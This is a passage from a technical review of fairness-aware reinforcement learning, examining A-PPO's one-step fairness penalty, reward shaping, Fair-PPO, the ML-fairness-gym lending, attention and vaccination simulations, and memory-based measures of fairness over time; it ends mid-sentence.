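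Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, writing that A-PPO encourages a smaller disparity at the next step "without considering the whole future". They compared A-PPO with R-PPO on a harder version of the vaccination task, in which people who have recovered can become susceptible again. R-PPO reached a disparity of 0.01, though with much lower reward, while A-PPO's disparity stayed relatively large. This result fits the horizon argument but doesn't prove it, because the two algorithms also differ in their weights and in the form of the penalty.

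The short horizon fits badly with the method's motivation. Yu and colleagues warn on their poster that "maximizing immediate fairness may be detrimental for long-term fairness". The decrease-in-violation term acts only on immediate fairness, so only the disparity measure, which covers all decisions so far, can account for the longer term.

### The same difference placed in the reward

If the weakness is looking only one step ahead, moving the change in disparity into the reward, where later steps count, would not fix it in the simplest form, because the best policy would stay the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, published by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999, proves this for a general kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. An extra reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is a function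 of the state called a potential, leaves the best policy unchanged.

Choosing $\Phi = -\Delta$ turns this into a fairness signal, $\Delta(s_t)-\gamma\Delta(s_{t+1})$, which is positive when the disparity falls. Its discounted sum over the future is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(\Delta(s_{t+k})-\gamma\,\Delta(s_{t+k+1})\bigr)=\Delta(s_t),$$

because each disparity after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum depends only on where the bank starts. It adds $\Delta(s_t)$ to the action value of every action and to the value of the state, and it disappears when one subtracts the second from the first to get the advantage. In the example, the bank would gain from action A at first and lose the gain again later.

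A-PPO keeps only the first term of such a sum. That term influences the policy because there are no later terms to cancel it.

The decrease-in-violation term differs from a shaping reward because it has no $\gamma$ and, more importantly, is one-sided. If it were placed in the reward, rises and falls in the disparity would therefore not cancel. A disparity that rose by 0.10 and fell back five times would incur a total penalty of 0.50 before weighting and discounting, while one that stayed high without moving would incur none. A bank trained on this reward would learn to avoid fluctuations in the gap, but not necessarily to close it.

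Simulations that stop after a fixed number of steps $T$ are also an exception. The sum is then $\Delta(s_0)-\gamma^T\Delta(s_T)$, so the shaping reward amounts to a penalty on the final disparity unless the designer sets the final potential to zero. This penalty might be more useful than the original term to a designer who cares about the final gap.

### Which decisions the active term favours

In lending, the decrease-in-violation term depends on how each decision changes a group's true positive rate. Suppose the bank has seen $n$ applicants from a group who would repay, and has approved a share $q$ of them. Approving one more such applicant raises the group's rate by $(1-q)/(n+1)$, and refusing one lowers it by $q/(n+1)$. Applicants who would default do not affect the rate.

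Let group 1 be ahead, with a true positive rate of $q_1$ against $q_2$ in group 2, and let the gap exceed the tolerance. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ good applicants on record, two kinds of decision widen the gap:

- Approving a good applicant from group 1 widens it by $(1-q_1)/(n_1+1)$.
- Refusing a good applicant from group 2 widens it by $q_2/(n_2+1)$.

The term therefore pushes the bank to refuse more people in the group that is ahead and approve more in the group that is behind. Which push is stronger depends on the share of good applicants the bank already approves. With equal numbers on record and rates of 0.80 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2, the penalty for refusing in group 2 is three times the penalty for approving in group 1, so most of the pressure is towards approving more people. At rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the penalty for approving in group 1 is seven times the penalty for refusing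 in group 2, so most of the pressure is towards refusing more. The term thus pushes a bank that already approves few good applicants towards the policy of refusing everyone.

### A signal that fades

Both changes have $n+1$ in the denominator, so as the record grows, each new decision moves the rate less and the penalty shrinks. The table uses rates of 0.80 and 0.60.

| Good applicants on record in each group | Gap widens after approving one in group 1 | Gap widens after refusing one in group 2 |
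|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0182 | 0.0545 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0059 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00006 |

The profit from a good loan does not shrink in this way. After a few hundred applicants, the unnormalised penalty is likely to be far too small to change a decision unless $\beta_2$ is very large. The value-thresholding term keeps its full size while the gap lasts, but it cancels. Measuring it after the decision, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does for qualification, would prevent this, but its effect would still fade because the difference between approving and refusing a good applicant would then be $1/(n+1)$.

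The published weights are consistent with a fading signal. In the attention-allocation task, where Yu and colleagues used the raw terms, they set $\beta_0$ to 0.05 and $\beta_2$ to 0.63, giving the decrease-in-violation term more than twelve times the weight of the ordinary advantage. The disparity in this task is also a difference between cumulative ratios, with the number of incidents so far in the denominator. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weights, so the fading signal is only one possible reason for the larger $\beta_2$.

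Min-max normalisation, used in lending, can restore the size of the signal, depending on what is in the batch. If all the decisions come from late in a run, normalisation stretches their small changes to fill the range from 0 to 1. If the batch mixes early and late decisions, the larger changes from the early ones set the range. Suppose the largest early increase in the gap is 0.0545 and a late refusal widens it by 0.0006. After normalisation, the early decision scores 0, the late refusal 0.989 and a harmless decision 1. From such a batch, the policy would learn about fairness mostly from the first few dozen applicants in each run.

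This problem is smaller in the vaccination task. Each run lasts only 20 steps, and the measure divides vaccinations by new infections plus one, so one early vaccination can change it a lot.

### The case for a one-step penalty

The cumulative measure makes the signal fade, but it also makes the short horizon less harmful. Refusing a good applicant in group 2 immediately leaves that group's true positive rate $1/(n+1)$ lower than approving them would. After $m$ more good applicants from the group, the rate is still $1/(n+m+1)$ lower, if the bank treats those applicants the same way in both cases. As long as group 1 stays ahead, the one-step change in the gap therefore has the same sign as the decision's direct effect on every later gap.

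The sign can be wrong only if the decision also changes the population or the bank's later decisions enough to outweigh the direct effect. In the simulated bank, the indirect effect of lending to a good applicant is mostly in the same direction as the direct effect, because repayment raises the applicant's score and makes later approvals more likely. The short horizon is more likely to cause problems in attention allocation, yet Yu and colleagues found that A-PPO most clearly outperformed R-PPO in a harder version of that task.

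A one-step penalty is also less noisy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the advantage estimate effectively sums the surprises of about the next 17 decisions. In R-PPO, each surprise contains a fairness penalty that depends on later applicants and on luck with repayments. A value function can remove the predictable part of this, but in lending the networks receive only the applicant's score and group. The value estimate for an applicant is therefore the same whether the bank's disparity is 0.20 or 0.02, and the variation in the penalty stays in the advantage estimate. A-PPO's penalty depends only on the current decision and the disparities immediately before and after it.

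Xu and colleagues replace A-PPO's penalty with an advantage that counts fairness effects at all future steps. This takes more computation because they have to train additional value networks. In the three simulations of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, their algorithm took 72% to 79% longer to train than A-PPO.

A one-step penalty is therefore a reasonable choice when the direct effects of decisions dominate and either the record is short or the user rescales the penalty. The analysis gives much less reason to keep the value-thresholding term, at least when the disparity is measured before the decision.

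### A penalty in the loss

A fairness penalty can also be added directly to the function that PPO optimises, instead of to the reward or the advantage. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*. In their setting, many agents act in a shared environment and collect their own rewards. Some agents have a sensitive attribute, such as an impairment that slows them down, and fairness means that agents with and without the attribute collect the same average reward.

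Their algorithm, Fair-PPO, takes the usual PPO objective and subtracts $\lambda L^{\text{fair}}$, where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty and

$$L^{\text{fair}}_t=\alpha\,\bigl|\bar G_1-\bar G_0\bigr|+\beta\,\bigl|\bar V_1(s_t)-\bar V_0(s_t)\bigr| .$$

$\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the average total rewards of the two groups in the last episode, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the averages of what the agents' value functions predict from the current state. La Malfa and colleagues call the part based on past rewards retrospective and the part based on predictions prospective. The prospective part is meant to account for outcomes beyond the next step, which A-PPO does not do.

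Training changes the policy through the gradient of this objective, so a part of the penalty affects the policy only if it varies with the network's parameters. La Malfa and colleagues do not explain how the gradient passes through the penalty, so the following is inferred from the formula. The retrospective part consists of rewards that the agents have already collected, which are fixed by the time the update starts, so their gradient is zero. These rewards could still contribute to a policy gradient if they multiplied the log-probabilities of the actions, as an advantage does, but this formula does not combine them that way.

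The prospective part can pass a gradient because its predictions come from a network that is being trained. The gradient reaches the policy directly only if the policy and the value function share parameters, as the use of $\theta$ for both suggests. Even then, the easiest way to reduce this part may be to predict equal rewards for both groups, whether or not they receive them. The ordinary value loss counteracts this by penalizing wrong predictions. A distorted value function would also change the advantages and so affect the policy indirectly, but it would not necessarily make the policy fairer.

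La Malfa and colleagues tested 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25; when both are zero, Fair-PPO is plain PPO. They compared the results with two earlier methods for fair multi-agent learning. FEN has a controller that switches between efficient and fair behaviour, and SOTO combines a self-interested policy with one that optimises social welfare.

The first test is a version of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents who prefer red berries compete with agents who prefer blue ones. Half of each side can move only every second turn. Several combinations gave a smaller reward gap between fast and slow agents than PPO did, though rewards were generally lower. In the fairest combinations, agents spent more time ripening bushes, which helps others, and less time eating. Fair-PPO did about as well as SOTO. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents exhausted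 the berries and earned far lower rewards.

The second test, HospitalSim, has three learning agents that route patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. Fairness here concerns the patients, some of whom have impaired mobility.

| | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 |
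| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |

Two of the Fair-PPO settings were within 3% of PPO on both the number of patients treated and the gap between groups. The third had a 22% smaller gap but treated 35% fewer patients, and the gap may have shrunk partly because both groups received less treatment. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO with a gap only a third larger, and many hospitals would prefer that.

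It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the penalty. In a separate comparison that measured the gap within each priority level, plain PPO treated 63.85 patients a day instead of 105.92. If results vary that much between experiments without a fairness term, a drop to 68.69 is weak evidence of the penalty's effect. The same comparison includes a Fair-PPO run with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the retrospective part of the penalty. Its gap was 2% smaller than PPO's for high-priority patients, 2% larger for medium priority and 8% smaller for low priority. Differences of that size are consistent with the retrospective part passing no gradient.

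## The original simulations and how demanding they were

In theory, A-PPO's penalty only weakly encourages fair decisions. Yet Yu and colleagues report that A-PPO roughly matched or outperformed R-PPO in all three of their simulations (incident monitoring, lending and vaccination). The simulators come from ML-fairness-gym, the Google collection that also contains the simulated bank.

| | Attention allocation | Lending | Vaccination |
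|---|---|---|---|
| Decision at each step | Divide 6 units of attention among 5 or 10 sites | Approve or reject one applicant | Vaccinate one person or nobody |
| Reward | 1 per incident discovered, minus 0.25 per incident missed | Change in the bank's cash | Share of people not infected |
| Disparity | Largest gap between sites in the share of incidents discovered | Gap in true positive rates | Gap between communities in vaccinations per new infection |
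| Hand-designed policies | Greedy | Greedy; equality of opportunity | Random; most neighbours first |
| Trials | 10 | 10 | 200 |

In each test, Yu and colleagues also compared A-PPO with R-PPO, G-PPO and the constrained algorithm CPO. They published the results as curves, without a table of final values, so it is easier to tell which policy did better than by how much. They describe the trials as evaluation runs and do not report how many times they trained each policy. Repeating the evaluation averages out chance variation in the simulation but not in training, where two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies.

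### Dividing attention among sites

In attention allocation, a monitor has to discover incidents at several sites. At every step, the simulator draws a random number of incidents for each site from a Poisson distribution whose average is the site's current incident rate. Each unit of attention can discover one incident, so if a site has four incidents and receives three units, the monitor misses one. The site's incident rate then falls by 0.1 for each unit it received, or rises by 0.1 if it received none.

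Xu and colleagues, who later reran this test, list the starting rates of the five sites as 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1.5. The expected total at the first step is therefore 22.5 incidents, of which the monitor can discover at most 6.

The hand-designed policy is greedy. It estimates each site's rate and places its units one at a time, always where the next unit is most likely to discover an incident. With five sites, all three PPO variants earned more reward than this policy. A-PPO and R-PPO did equally well, while G-PPO earned less and was the least fair. The greedy policy had the smallest disparity at the end of the run, but A-PPO and R-PPO were more consistently fair over the whole of it. (In the caption to the plots, Yu and colleagues write that every learned policy was fairer than the greedy one, which contradicts their own text.)

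CPO did badly with five sites, for a reason that casts doubt on the reward. Yu and colleagues explain that CPO pushed the incident rates to zero early in the run, which would be the best possible result if the incidents were accidents or crimes. But the reward is given for discoveries, so a monitor that prevents every incident gets nothing, while one that lets five incidents happen at each step and discovers them all gets 5 per step. The PPO policies learned to keep the rates in a range that left incidents to discover.

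### Why ten sites are harder

Yu and colleagues then raised the number of sites to ten and kept the six units of attention. Under the greedy policy, incident rates rose out of control. They point out that the monitor can no longer lower the rate at every site simultaneously. Under the simulator's update rule, six units always remove 0.6 from the total incident rate as long as no rate has reached zero, and every neglected site adds 0.1.

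| Sites that receive attention | Change in total rate, 5 sites | Change in total rate, 10 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 6 | not possible | −0.2 |

With five sites, the total falls no matter how badly the monitor spreads its attention, but with ten sites, it falls only if the monitor covers at least five of them.

The greedy policy tends to cover fewer sites. At the five starting rates, it would send three units to the busiest site, two to the next and one to the third, assuming it had estimated the rates correctly. It concentrates its units even more when rates are high, because a busy site is almost certain to have several incidents. If one site had a rate of 20 and the others had rates of 10, it would send five of its six units to the first site. With ten sites, the total rate would then rise by 0.2 per step, which probably worsens the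 collapse by making the policy concentrate its units further.

A-PPO did significantly better than R-PPO on both reward and disparity in this version, its clearest win in any of the three tests. CPO earned more reward than A-PPO early in the run and matched it on fairness, so the main reason to prefer A-PPO here is that it trained two to three times faster. The greedy policy missed many incidents but was still fairer than R-PPO and G-PPO.

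Yu and colleagues conclude from the ten-site result that advantage regularisation is more robust than a penalty in the reward. However, their published settings use one set of weights per method for both five and ten sites, including a weight of 10 for R-PPO's penalty. With ten sites, the disparity is the largest gap among 45 pairs of sites instead of 10, so a weight that suits the easier version may not suit the harder one. A fairer comparison would try several weights for each method. The settings also cover training on both versions, so the test measures policies trained for ten sites and does not show how a policy trained for five would perform if conditions changed.

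### What the reward curves include

Yu and colleagues write that G-PPO's lower reward with five sites was to be expected "because the evaluation metric includes the fairness constraint term". The reward curve in attention allocation therefore combines incidents discovered with a deduction for disparity. A policy can score higher by discovering more incidents, by being fairer, or both. Yu kept the sentence unchanged in the 2024 thesis and added no results for incidents alone.

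Neither text gives the weight of the deduction. If it is the same as in R-PPO's training reward, a disparity 0.2 above the tolerance would subtract 2 points per step, when discoveries can earn at most 6. That could easily change which policy scores highest.

This weakens the claim that A-PPO improves both reward and fairness, since part of the gain in reward may be the gain in fairness counted again. If the evaluation used R-PPO's training reward, then with ten sites A-PPO beat R-PPO on the score that R-PPO was trained to maximise. That would suggest either that the penalty in the advantage made learning easier or that R-PPO needed more training. Separate curves for discovered incidents, missed incidents and disparity would have helped to settle the matter.

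### Lending

The lending test uses the simulated bank with seven credit scores. Xu and colleagues describe its dynamics in more detail. The simulator represents each group as a distribution over scores and does not track individuals. When an applicant repays, the simulator moves a small fixed share of the group from the applicant's score to a higher one.

One of the two hand-designed policies maximises profit. The other maximises profit subject to equal true positive rates, using the exact score distributions and repayment probabilities it is given. The learned policies have to discover what they need by trial and error.

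The equality-of-opportunity policy was the fairest, but A-PPO earned more and kept the disparity competitive. A-PPO could earn more even though the other policy had perfect information, because it faces only a soft penalty and learns from later rewards as well as immediate ones. Yu and colleagues still rank A-PPO above R-PPO, though by a smaller margin than with ten sites, which they attribute to the simpler task. CPO was among the fairest policies but predictably failed to make a profit, because it lent to very few people.

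A-PPO, R-PPO and the equality-of-opportunity policy also earned more than G-PPO and the profit-maximising policy, which had no fairness term. The plot shows the bank's cash, so these were differences in profit. Yu and colleagues explain that the fairer policies made more loans, and that a bank can't make money without lending.

G-PPO trains on profit alone, and Yu and colleagues describe the same inputs and actions for all three PPO variants, so G-PPO could have learned the policy that A-PPO learned. If that policy earns more, G-PPO either stopped at a worse one or maximised a discounted return that favours different decisions from those that maximise the bank's final cash. The result is better evidence of a weakness in G-PPO's training than of a general rule that fairness raises profit. The fairness penalty may have helped by encouraging more loans, because its decrease-in-violation term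 pushes towards more approvals when the bank already approves most good applicants.

### Vaccinating a karate club

The vaccination simulator comes from Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*. Each person in a network is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every step, a susceptible person with $k$ infected neighbours catches the disease with probability

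$$1-(1-\tau)^k ,$$

where $\tau$ is the chance of catching it from one neighbour. With $\tau = 0.5$, two infected neighbours give a 75% chance of infection. An infected person recovers with probability $\rho$ and can't be infected again. Vaccination moves a susceptible person straight to the recovered state and does nothing for anyone else.

Atwood and colleagues wanted a problem that rewards planning. They show networks where treating the most useful person at each step is worse than planning two treatments together, and others where it is better to see where the disease spreads before using a single dose. They also show that an equal chance of treatment does not give everyone an equal chance of staying healthy, because people in central positions are more exposed.

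One network in the original simulations is the Karate Club graph, which records social ties among 34 members of a real club. With $\tau$ and $\rho$ both at 0.5 and no vaccination, the members had a total of 58 sick days on average. Simple rules that gave the most central members priority for vaccination reduced this total to between 25 and 26. A policy trained with deep reinforcement learning did worse than these rules.

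Yu and colleagues used the same network and the same $\tau$ but lowered $\rho$ to 0.005, which raises the average length of an illness from two steps to 200. Because the simulation lasts only 20 steps, an infected person has less than a 10% chance of recovering before it ends. Every run also starts with the same patient, the most connected person in the network, so the policy needs to learn only one network and one starting point. The disease spreads for one step before the first vaccination and can reach most of the club within a few steps, so the decisions that affect anyone's health probably come early.

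Yu and colleagues divided the club into two communities with the Girvan–Newman algorithm, which repeatedly removes the tie that lies on the most shortest paths between people until the network falls apart. Atwood and colleagues had compared sick days between communities. Yu and colleagues instead compare vaccinations per new infection:

$$\Delta(s_t)=\left|\frac{\text{vaccinations}_1}{\text{new infections}_1+1}-\frac{\text{vaccinations}_2}{\text{new infections}_2+1}\right| ,$$

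with all counts running from the start of the simulation.

This measure probably counts vaccinations that have no medical effect. The simulator lets the policy vaccinate people who are already infected, and the two hand-designed policies do so once no susceptible people are left. Yu and colleagues report that the disparity of the most-neighbours-first policy grew linearly over time, which is what would happen if those doses counted and the policy kept vaccinating the same well-connected, infected person.

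Suppose each community has had 11 new infections, and the first has received six doses and the second two. The disparity is 6/12 − 2/12 = 0.33. Giving four doses to infected people in the second community would reduce it to zero without preventing any infections. Late in a run, a policy can therefore become fairer on this measure with almost no harm to health. The disparity would also fall if more people in the first community became infected, though that would not make the policy fairer in the ordinary sense.

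A-PPO and R-PPO both quickly drove the disparity towards zero and earned about the same reward, with R-PPO very slightly ahead. Both outperformed the random policy, the most-neighbours-first policy and G-PPO. CPO earned the lowest reward but was among the fairest. Yu and colleagues found no significant advantage for A-PPO over R-PPO here.

The vaccination rewards also seem to include a fairness term. Yu and colleagues write that the rewards of G-PPO and the most-neighbours-first policy fell because those policies failed "to satisfy the fairness evaluation objective". They also use fairness to explain why the random policy's reward rose during the run. The thesis has the same wording. The share of healthy people could not have risen much, because with 30 people infected, $\rho = 0.005$ gives about one recovery every seven steps. The higher rewards of A-PPO and R-PPO are therefore not clear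 evidence that they kept more people healthy.

### The rerun on the original settings

Xu and colleagues reran the five-site attention test and the vaccination test with A-PPO, R-PPO, their own algorithm and G-PPO, which has no fairness term. In vaccination, the three methods with a fairness term ended with almost the same low disparity, and Xu and colleagues' algorithm earned the highest reward of the four. In attention allocation, all four methods had nearly the same low disparity, and G-PPO's was about 0.05.

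They concluded that both tasks were too easy to show which method reduces disparity best, so they built harder versions for their main comparison. Their harder attention task also drops the reward for discovered incidents and penalises only missed ones.

The rerun does not exactly reproduce A-PPO as Yu and colleagues trained it. In attention allocation, they gave the decrease-in-violation term 12.6 times the weight of the ordinary advantage. Xu and colleagues gave it 0.15 times that weight, which makes this part of the penalty 84 times weaker. Xu and colleagues also set the tolerance at 0.05, about the disparity that a policy trained on reward alone already had, so A-PPO's penalty had very little left to penalise by the end of training. The rerun shows that the five-site task barely needs a fairness method, but it provides little evidence of how strong A-PPO's penalty can be.

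It doesn't contradict the original ranking either, because G-PPO can be the least fair of several policies and still have a small disparity. But ranking policies by disparities that small has little practical importance.

Xu and colleagues did not change the lending simulator, and the methods' results did differ there. The reductions they report imply a disparity of about 0.16 for G-PPO and somewhat more than 0.08 for A-PPO and R-PPO, compared with 0.02 for their own algorithm. Lending is therefore harder than the other two original settings, but A-PPO was already only slightly better than R-PPO there in the first paper.

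The rerun did not include the ten-site attention task, so the only evidence for A-PPO's one clear win over R-PPO is the original paper's ten trials. Those trials used one choice of weights for each method, and the reward curve includes fairness. The win may well be real, but it needs a replication that reports incidents and disparity separately.

### What the simulators take for granted

All three tests rely on a simulator that can be reset, because A-PPO has to make many bad decisions before it makes good ones. Each new run begins with the original credit scores or a healthy network. A real bank can't undo the defaults from its first thousand attempts, and a health service can't repeat an epidemic.

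Training also took many attempts. Xu and colleagues trained their policies for 2 million steps in lending, 10 million in the original vaccination task and 20 million in the original attention task. Each vaccination run lasts 20 steps, so that policy trained on 500,000 epidemics among the same 34 people. A bank that decides on 1,000 applications a day would need about five and a half years to make 2 million decisions, and by then its early decisions would have changed the population it was learning about.

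A bank could train the policy in a simulator and then use it on real applicants. The result would depend on how well the simulator predicted their behaviour, which none of these experiments tested.

The groups are also fixed. In the lending simulation, everyone belongs to exactly one known group. In the vaccination simulation, an algorithm assigns people to communities before the run begins, and these assignments never change, although real social ties might change during an epidemic.

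The simulations' rules also stay the same throughout. In lending, a given score always means the same probability of repayment in both groups. There is no recession, and applicants do not learn how to influence their scores. In attention allocation, a unit of attention lowers the incident rate by the same amount at every site, and nobody moves an activity elsewhere to avoid the monitor. Because the rules never change, training does not reward a policy for detecting changes in them.

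The simulators also supply information that a real decision-maker would lack, such as whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The attention disparity counts all incidents at each site, including those nobody discovered. ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* presents access to such outcomes as one of the main benefits of simulation. These outcomes are useful for checking whether a policy is fair, but A-PPO also needs them during training to calculate its penalty.

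Atwood and colleagues stated that their vaccination problem was an idealisation. They wrote that optimising vaccination in this way was not worthwhile in practice, because real social networks are not known with certainty and treatment is difficult to deliver so precisely. The guide to the gym's simulators, *Environments*, calls them "stylized toy examples" and warns that good performance in them is never enough to certify a system for real use. The developers recommend the simulations as a companion to real data and field tests.

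No bank, health service or other organisation appears to have reported using A-PPO to make real decisions. Yu's thesis, submitted two years after the paper, contains the same three simulations and no field trial. Other researchers have compared their own algorithms with A-PPO, also in simulation.

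## Measuring unfairness over a whole history

### A penalty for something outside the state

In A-PPO's formula, the disparity $\Delta(s_t)$ is a function of the current state. But in all three simulations the disparity compares running totals, and Yu and colleagues note that their metrics include data from past steps. Xu and colleagues object that such a disparity depends on the whole history of states and decisions, which the current state does not contain.

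Two hypothetical banks have the same cash, the same credit scores in the population and the same applicant waiting, a person from group 2 who would repay, but their histories differ by chance. Bank A has approved 40 of 50 good applicants in group 1 and 20 of 50 in group 2, while bank B has done the reverse. Both have a gap in approval rates of 0.40. If bank A approves the applicant, its gap narrows to 0.388 and the decrease-in-violation term is zero. If bank B does the same, its gap widens to 0.404 and it incurs a penalty of 0.004 before weighting.

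The same action in the same state therefore leads to different penalties depending on the history, so the fairness part of the problem is not Markov. This removes the usual guarantee that some policy based only on the current state is as good as any other.

The lending policy's only inputs are the applicant's score and group, so it has to approve this applicant with the same probability in both banks. Suppose the two situations are equally common in training. The penalty for refusing is 0.008 in bank A and zero in bank B, while the penalty for approving is zero in bank A and 0.004 in bank B. The average penalty is 0.002 lower for approving, so the policy learns to approve slightly more often in both banks, although this widens the gap in bank B. Group 2 starts with lower scores and is probably behind for most of a run, so a fixed preference for its members is usually right. But the policy's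 inputs don't show when the gap has closed and the preference should end.

### What memory adds

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness over time is often inherently non-Markovian. They therefore add a memory to the state. The memory has a starting value, and a rule updates it using its current value, the action and the new state.

The bank could track the disparity with four counters, two for each group, recording the number of good applicants so far and the number of those it approved. With the counters in the state, the disparity is a function of the state, and standard algorithms apply again. The policy could favour borderline applicants from group 2 when that group is behind and stop once it has caught up. R-PPO would also benefit, because its value function could then predict the penalties that result from a large gap.

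Adding only the disparity to the state would not be quite enough, because the effect of the next decision also depends on how many applicants the rates are based on. A true positive rate of 0.80 could come from approving 8 of 10 good applicants or 800 of 1,000. Refusing the next good applicant lowers the rate to 0.727 in the first case and to 0.799 in the second. Kumar and Yeoh (2025) prove in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* that, in general, a running average is not Markov unless the state also contains the number of steps or an equivalent denominator.

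Alamdari and colleagues work out when a finite memory is enough. The quantities that describe how each person or group has fared must take only finitely many values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute them from the history. Counters that grow forever fail this test. Counters stay bounded in a simulation of fixed length, so the limit matters more for a bank that keeps lending indefinitely.

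Their lending experiment is small. Four people, two in each group, apply for loans over 40 steps, and the bank grants one loan at a time. Repayment probabilities start at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other. At each step, the reward is minus the difference between the groups in loans received so far, and the bank incurs a large penalty if it misses a 10% profit margin at the end. Four learners differ in what they remember:

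- Full stores the number of loans to each group.
- Min stores the same numbers after subtracting the smaller one from both.
- RNN has no explicit counters and uses a recurrent network, which learns for itself what to carry from one step to the next.
- FairQCM has the same memory as Min, but also trains on invented experience.

FairQCM invents experience by taking a recorded step and replacing its loan counts with others. Repayments and credit scores don't depend on the counts, so it can compute what would have followed without running the simulator again. PPO could not use these invented steps directly, because it assumes that the recorded actions came from its recent policy, and a policy with memory might have acted differently with other counts. FairQCM achieved the best fairness scores, the recurrent network beat some of the explicit memories, and all four learners reached the profit target.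 The experiment had no learner without memory, so it doesn't measure how much memory helps.

### How much to remember

Kumar and Yeoh did include such a learner. In their simulation, an allocator gives two items to two of ten people at each step. Two of the ten always value the items highly, so an allocator that maximizes only efficiency would keep choosing them. Kumar and Yeoh trained PPO for a million steps on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated each setting ten times.

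Without memory, the allocator was unfair at every length. With each person's total so far in the state, it was fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than the allocator without memory. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the collapse to totals that keep growing, which makes the state space larger and learning harder. They replace the total with a discounted one,

$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

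where $u_t$ is what the person receives at step $t$ and $\gamma_p$ is a discount factor for the past. The discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma_p)$ times the largest possible $u_t$. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, an allocation loses half its weight after 69 steps. The allocators with discounted memory kept learning fair policies at all lengths. (A memory of differences only, like Min, might also keep the numbers small, but Kumar and Yeoh do not report trying one.)

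The same change would help with A-PPO's fading signal. If the bank discounted its four counters by 0.99 at every step, the discounted count of good applicants could never exceed 100 in either group. One more decision would then still move the true positive rate noticeably, however long the bank had been lending.

The drawback is that a refusal 500 steps ago keeps less than 1% of its weight, so a bank that mistreated a group for years would count as fair after a few hundred equal decisions. Kumar and Yeoh defend this partly with psychological research in which people judged old wrongs more leniently. They also give a case where full memory seems too strict: if Alice is the only participant for ten steps and Bob then joins, an allocator that equalises totals gives everything to Bob until he has caught up. This is a good argument for not counting the time before someone could apply, but a weaker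 one for discounting refusals of people who did apply.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) limits memory more simply, by computing disparities over a sliding window of recent decisions. According to the paper, processing the full history takes too much computation, mainly because some of its measures compare every new person with every earlier one. Group rates don't have this problem, since they can be computed from a few counters. The bank still needs some history because it sees one applicant at a time and, as the paper explains, a gap between groups can't be measured at a step that involves only some of them.

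### Adding up gaps or comparing totals

When every step includes all groups, one can either add up the gaps between groups at each step, or add up each group's decisions over all steps and compare the totals. Xu and colleagues use the example of a bank that aims for equal approval rates over two days to show how much the two results can differ.

| | Blue applicants approved | Red applicants approved | Gap in approval rates |
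|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both days | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 | 99/101 ≈ 0.98 |

The daily gaps add up to zero, although the bank approved nearly every blue applicant and almost no red ones.

Now suppose the bank gives its single red approval to one of the 100 red applicants on day 1 instead. The totals stay the same, but the squared daily gaps add up to 0.0001 + 1 = 1.0001. A bank that minimises daily gaps would therefore approve the red applicant on day 2, only because fewer red people applied that day. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination. One decision moves the group's daily rate by 1/100 on day 1 and by 1 on day 2, so people in the same group count differently depending on when they apply.

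One target of this criticism is *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, in which Yin, Raab and colleagues add up squared gaps in approval rates over a fixed number of steps and keep the sum under a limit. The worst of the criticism doesn't apply to their setting, where the state is the distribution of the whole population and the action is a classifier that decides about everyone at once. The example above depends on the number of applicants swinging between 1 and 100, which can't happen if the bank classifies the whole population every time and the groups keep their sizes.

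Per-step gaps also have a technical advantage in that setting. Each gap depends only on the current state and action, so their sum has an ordinary value function. Yin and colleagues further assume that the dynamics are linear in some known features, and prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall in reward and the total excess unfairness both grow only as the square root of the number of training episodes. The average of each per episode therefore shrinks towards zero.

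Comparing only the final totals can also miss unfairness in timing. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, country A has received all of its doses after two months and country B has received none. Alamdari and colleagues therefore suggest checking the totals at regular intervals, or even at every step. A-PPO checks its running totals after every decision, so its measure would reflect this imbalance.

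### The equal long-term benefit rate

Xu and colleagues measure unfairness using totals over the whole history and derive a training algorithm from them. They describe each group by its supply, meaning what it receives, and its demand, meaning what it needs or qualifies for.

| | Supply | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approved applicants who would repay | All applicants who would repay |
| Vaccination | Vaccinations given | New infections |
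| Attention allocation | Incidents discovered | All incidents |

If $S_g$ and $D_g$ are the supply and demand of group $g$ at a single step, the expected discounted totals are

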